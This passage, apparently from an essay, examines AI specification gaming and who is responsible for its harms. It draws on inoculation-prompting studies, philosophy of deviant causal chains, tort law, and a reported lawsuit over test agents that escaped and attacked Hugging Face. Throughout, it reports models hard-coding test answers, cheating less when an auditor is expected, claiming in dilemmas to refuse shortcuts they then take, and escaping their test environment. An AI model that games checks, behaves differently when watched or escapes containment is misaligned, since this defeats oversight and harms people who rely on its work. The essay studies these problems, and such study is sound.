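Hu and colleagues also tested whether exploits spread between models, using models that had learned about the tricks from documents rather than from these prompts. They showed a model without that training several programs written by one of these models, taken from a library of solutions that had "previously passed", then gave it a different problem. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 85 per cent of its programs and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 per cent. Nobody had permitted the trick, but a model could take such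 a library as a sign of what the team accepts. It could also copy the trick without recognising it, because the trick sat in a file that looks like an ordinary part of the testing setup, and then it wouldn't be exploiting a flaw intentionally.

### Permission, or just different words?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models understood they had permission. On this view, training ties the exploit to the words in the prompt, so the exploit becomes less common when those words are removed. The designer's wishes then affect the model only through words that act as a learned cue.

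Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found good evidence for this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing material for a class. In another experiment, the training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and the data taught it to answer as Hitler. Telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters could then make it answer as Hitler again. Someone who had understood the permission wouldn't mistake a prohibition for it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise reports that negating the training prompt often still elicits misbehaviour.

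In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a 2026 forum post, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke found that irrelevant remarks, such as the fact that honey never spoils, sometimes gave much of the protection of a real inoculation prompt. A real prompt often protected less when they rephrased it in thousands of ways. They still think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the protection when the method works well.

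The sceptic's explanation is too narrow in one respect, because inoculation doesn't need words. Riché and colleagues first trained a small add-on to a model's network to produce the bad behaviour. They kept it attached and unchanged while the model learned its task, then removed it. This suppressed the behaviour about as well as a prompt or better, though the margins of error were wide. The add-on contains no text and permits nothing. It works by supplying the bad behaviour, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it.

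Other results are hard to explain by wording alone. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, and that prompts that elicited the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even with the training prompt back in place, although an exploit tied to the prompt's wording should have returned in full. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts that bring a suppressed behaviour back. Similarity between the model's representations of a prompt and the original predicted the prompt's effect better than similarity between their texts, though this is only a correlation in one family of models.

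How the model interprets a prompt probably matters, but it need not interpret the prompt as permission. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this more directly with a prompt that presented hacking as aligned behaviour. Misalignment stayed close to the level in models that had never learned to hack. Another model learned the same idea from invented documents. It stated the belief when asked, defended it in debate and spoke more favourably of its own hacks, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment. Believing that hacking is compatible with good behaviour is arguably different from being asked to hack on a particular occasion, but the result still counts against the idea that believing an exploit is acceptable is enough to prevent misalignment.

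A better test would put the same request to hack in two sets of training examples, coming from the programmer in one and from a stranger with no authority over the task in the other. If only the programmer's request protected the model, the model would be responding to her authority and not merely to a description of the behaviour.

The model would still be responding to the designer's wishes as stated in the prompt. Wichers and colleagues wanted working programs but asked for ones that fail on other inputs. A request the designer doesn't mean can affect what the model learns from an exploit, even though whether the exploit counts as gaming depends on what she wants.

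## Who answers for the result

Suppose a hospital uses the sorting function that returns stored answers for its ten test inputs. The function leaves patients' records in the wrong order, and a nurse gives someone the wrong dose. The programmer wrote the tests, a company trained the model, and the model wrote the code. If the model meant to pass the tests and passed them as it planned, its exploit wasn't a deviant causal chain, but we still don't know whose fault the wrong dose is.

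### A plan that runs through someone else

Some of the deviant causal chains that philosophers discuss pass through a second person's choices, much as a designer's plan passes through the system she trains. Christopher Peacocke described one in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). A man's nerves no longer carry signals to his muscles, but a neurophysiologist reads his intentions from his brain and decides to stimulate the muscles to match. When the man intends to raise his arm, it goes up. If he had intended a different movement, his arm would have made that one, so the case passes a test of sensitivity. Peacocke still denied that the man acts intentionally, because the chain runs through another person's decision to produce the movement.

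John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), thought that a ban on all such chains would exclude too much. If a helper only holds the two ends of a man's severed nerve together, the man still seems to raise his own arm. Bishop's condition is that if information about the movement goes back to anyone's mind for correction while the movement is happening, that mind must be the agent's own.

Both philosophers were writing about basic actions. A designer finishes hers, such as typing the code, before the trained system does anything. If a second agent acts later in the chain, the first usually still brings about the result intentionally. A manager who asks an assistant to post a letter gets it posted intentionally, even if the assistant chooses the postbox. But nobody intended the wrong dose, so for the hospital we need an account of responsibility for unintended results.

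In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the lawyers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The fire has almost gone out when a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second man caused the forest fire, although it would not have happened without the first. In their view, a free, deliberate and informed act takes over causal responsibility from whatever came before it. A breeze that revived the flames would not have taken over responsibility, and neither would a person who poured the petrol thinking it was water.

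A person who makes someone else's free act possible can still be responsible for the result. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in. The thief acted freely, but the court still held the decorator liable, because theft was the very thing he should have taken care to prevent.

### How people divide the blame

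Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people judge cases where the second agent is an AI in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. British and American participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

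In the first study, of 50 participants, Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. This is specification gaming if Brown wanted the money made legally. On average, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and Brown's at 42. Two later studies varied who chose the hacking and added a developer. Each cell in the table gives the average rating for causation, then for blame.

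| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the hacking | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | Not in the story |
| The user asked for the hacking, and the developer had ignored warnings from its own tests | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
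| The user asked for money, the AI chose hacking, and the developer had not tested the AI properly | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

The ratings partly follow Hart and Honoré's pattern. Participants held the AI mainly responsible when it chose hacking and Brown mainly responsible when he did, even though the AI did the hacking in both cases. But a human's choice relieved the AI of responsibility more than an AI's choice relieved the human. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to get money quickly and he decided to hack the bank. Brown's causal rating was above 90, while the AI's was below 30.

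Participants' ratings of the developer are evidence against the idea that an AI's choice clears everyone behind it of blame. In the last row of the table, participants blamed the developer more than the AI that did the hacking. They also blamed Brown less than when the story had no developer, even though in this version he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI didn't change significantly.

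These judgements depend a good deal on how the story is told. In a final study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the AI chose the hacking, this description reduced Brown's causal rating from 51 to 25, although he had done nothing different. The stories also state as fact that the AI decided "autonomously", which might be the main point in dispute after a real incident. So the ratings measure how people respond when told that an AI made its own choice. They don't establish whether a gaming system makes choices of the kind Hart and Honoré had in mind.

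### Tool or intervening agent

The boat in the lagoon didn't make a choice of that kind, because it knew nothing about races or what OpenAI wanted. It did adapt to its rewards, but so did the dolphin that tore up litter to get more fish, and nobody would say the dolphin took over responsibility from its handlers.

A language model is a more plausible candidate. When o3 described an exploit before carrying it out, it acted deliberately, at least in an undemanding sense. It is less clear that such systems are always informed, since Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken the real person it attacked for part of a simulation. It is harder still to say whether they are free, though Hart and Honoré judge whether an act is free by things like threats and lack of choice, not by where someone's desires came from.

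Even a free and informed model would usually differ from the man with the petrol, who wanted the forest to burn. The model that stored ten answers was trying to pass, and any harm to patients was at most a side effect, so it is a poor example of an agent that takes over responsibility.

The alternative is to call the system a tool that worked as built, but its maker can still be at fault. The maker of a circular saw, for example, can be at fault for leaving off the guard even if the saw works exactly as built.

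### "It did what it was trained to do"

People who blame the designer often argue that the system did just what it was trained to do. In a case of gaming, this can only mean that training rewarded the behaviour, since the designer didn't want it. To show that she was at fault, we also need to show that she could have foreseen this kind of result and didn't take reasonable care to prevent it.

Suppose two programmers receive the same function from the same model. One sends it straight to the hospital. The other first pays a reputable testing firm, which wrongly reports that the function works on every list. The exploit doesn't depart from the model's intent in either case, and the patient gets the same wrong dose, but only the first programmer was careless.

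The designer isn't excused either just because the result came about by a deviant route. If the coding agent whose garbled command happened to delete the right file also destroyed the hospital's only copy of its records, whoever let it work on that copy may still be at fault.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. Someone is careless if she omits a precaution when

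B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that checking the function on new lists costs $500 and would reliably reveal the exploit. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an exploit that causes $200,000 of harm, P × L is $2,000, and skipping the check is careless. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, P × L is only $200, and by this formula she may skip it.

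The formula has no term for the model's objective, but the objective can still affect the answer. A model that pursues high scores is more likely to produce a harmful exploit, which raises P. We judge the programmer, however, by the probability she had reason to expect. In 2016, OpenAI's team could reasonably be surprised by a boat that stayed in the lagoon instead of finishing the race. After ten years of published exploits, a company would find it harder to claim it didn't expect a system to game its tests.

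### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, made an argument of this kind when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

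To make this argument, the state doesn't need to prove what any of the agents wanted or understood. The complaint says that OpenAI's models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks, but it presents this as something OpenAI knew and should have guarded against. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The argument puts OpenAI in the position of the decorator, responsible for containing the agents even if they acted as deliberately as the thief.

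How much OpenAI had to foresee is open to dispute. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack another company because of a mistaken theory about how a scorer worked. It was much easier to predict that agents with hacking skills might escape a weak test environment and break into something. Carro and Lagnado similarly suggest that participants may have expected the developer to foresee some form of harm, not that particular bank hack. The complaint relies on this broader kind of foresight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If some of those incidents came before the attack, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect more.

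California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. That part of the case depends on what the company said and knew, not on predicting what agents will do. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money OpenAI gained from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law.

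In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Its point about other labs could help either side. If they all had this problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it, but its precautions may also have been no worse than the industry norm.

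### "It did it on purpose"

Acting intentionally is not enough to put an agent at fault, although people who blame the system infer fault from intent. A two-year-old may throw a phone into the bath entirely on purpose, and it may sink just as she hoped. We don't hold her at fault, because she doesn't understand what is wrong with it and we can't expect her to answer for it. To answer for an action in this sense, a person must be able to give reasons for it, accept that they were bad ones, and make amends or bear a penalty.

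Both requirements come up in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026), which uses "deviance" in a third sense, the criminologists' sense of breaking rules. Ozer and Nti draw on the sociologist Robert Merton, who described people who use illegitimate means to pursue a goal their society approves of. A bank robber whose plan works perfectly is deviant in this sense, although his robbery contains no deviant causal chain. Ozer and Nti say they borrow criminologists' theories as a source of measurements and hypotheses, and don't claim that machines are offenders.

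One experiment used 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The instructions told the model to follow the specification, said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade editing the test file. Seven models made 120 attempts each. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while the other five cheated in 65 to 100 per cent of their attempts.

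In 97 per cent of the 467 cheating attempts, two AI judges agreed that the model had recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In 34 per cent, they agreed that the model had called its own approach a hack, hard-coding or cheating.

But it was often unclear which rule the models should have followed. A model edited the test file, which the instructions plainly forbade, in only 27 of the 467 attempts. In the other 440, it changed its own program to satisfy the faulty test. That broke the specification, but no program could satisfy both it and all five tests. When Ozer and Nti added guidance saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 attempts. In Hand's terms, this precaution was a very small burden, at least for a designer who foresaw the conflict, so the result is also evidence about the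 designer's share of the fault.

The study gives less support to the idea that models can answer for what they do. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86 per cent of its coding attempts. If a model's statements about what it would do are such a poor guide to what it does, there is little reason to trust its apology or promise after an exploit. Some models were open about what they had done. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating attempts, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash didn't do so in any of its 120.

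Some models also behaved differently when they expected a check. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts, but in 26 of 60 when a note said that a human auditor would review every change. The note made little difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus. A model that responds to inspection is arguably already partly answerable, and retraining may well prevent its next exploit, as punishment is supposed to do for people. But retraining does nothing for the patient who received the wrong dose, and the model has no money of its own to compensate him.

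Even if a model could be at fault, its fault would not replace the designer's, any more than the thief's guilt cleared the decorator.

### Intent without a mind

A court may still need to decide whether an AI acted intentionally, because some legal rules require intent. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that a court can do this without deciding whether the AI has a mind. In their view, courts use legal intent to decide which acts have legal effect, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk, and it has never been only a description of what went on in someone's head.

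Gervais and Nay's first example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954. Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court held him to it because of what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. American statutes on electronic contracts go further and allow software to make a binding agreement that no human reviews at the time. Gervais and Nay say that the decision to use the software for such transactions supplies the intent. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent.

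Gervais and Nay would therefore ask whether a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the AI, which would not become a legal person or gain moral standing. If a company's software agreed to buy a thousand beds for the hospital, the company could not escape the contract by pointing out that software has no intentions.

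The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite as opponents, think the law should treat AI programs as risky agents *without* intentions. They point out that when something lacks intentions, courts can either ascribe an intention to it or apply a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. For the wrong dose, a standard of behaviour seems enough. A court can ask whether the programmer and the company took reasonable care, and ascribing an intention to the program would not change the answer.

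Two of Gervais and Nay's examples also don't show what to do when there may be no intention anywhere. Zehmer had a mind, and the court merely declined to rely on what he later said about it. A corporation acts through people who have intentions of their own. The statutes on electronic contracts are a better precedent. The functional view is useful there because a standard of reasonable care can't by itself turn an exchange between two programs into an agreement.

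Ascribing intent is riskier when the charge is deception. Suppose the model hid its stored answers from the hospital, and nobody at the company knew. A court that attributed the model's plan to the company could convict the company of a fraud that no employee had committed. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay propose targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which concern what people did when they deployed the system. Here they are closer to Ayres and Balkin than their disagreement about intent suggests.
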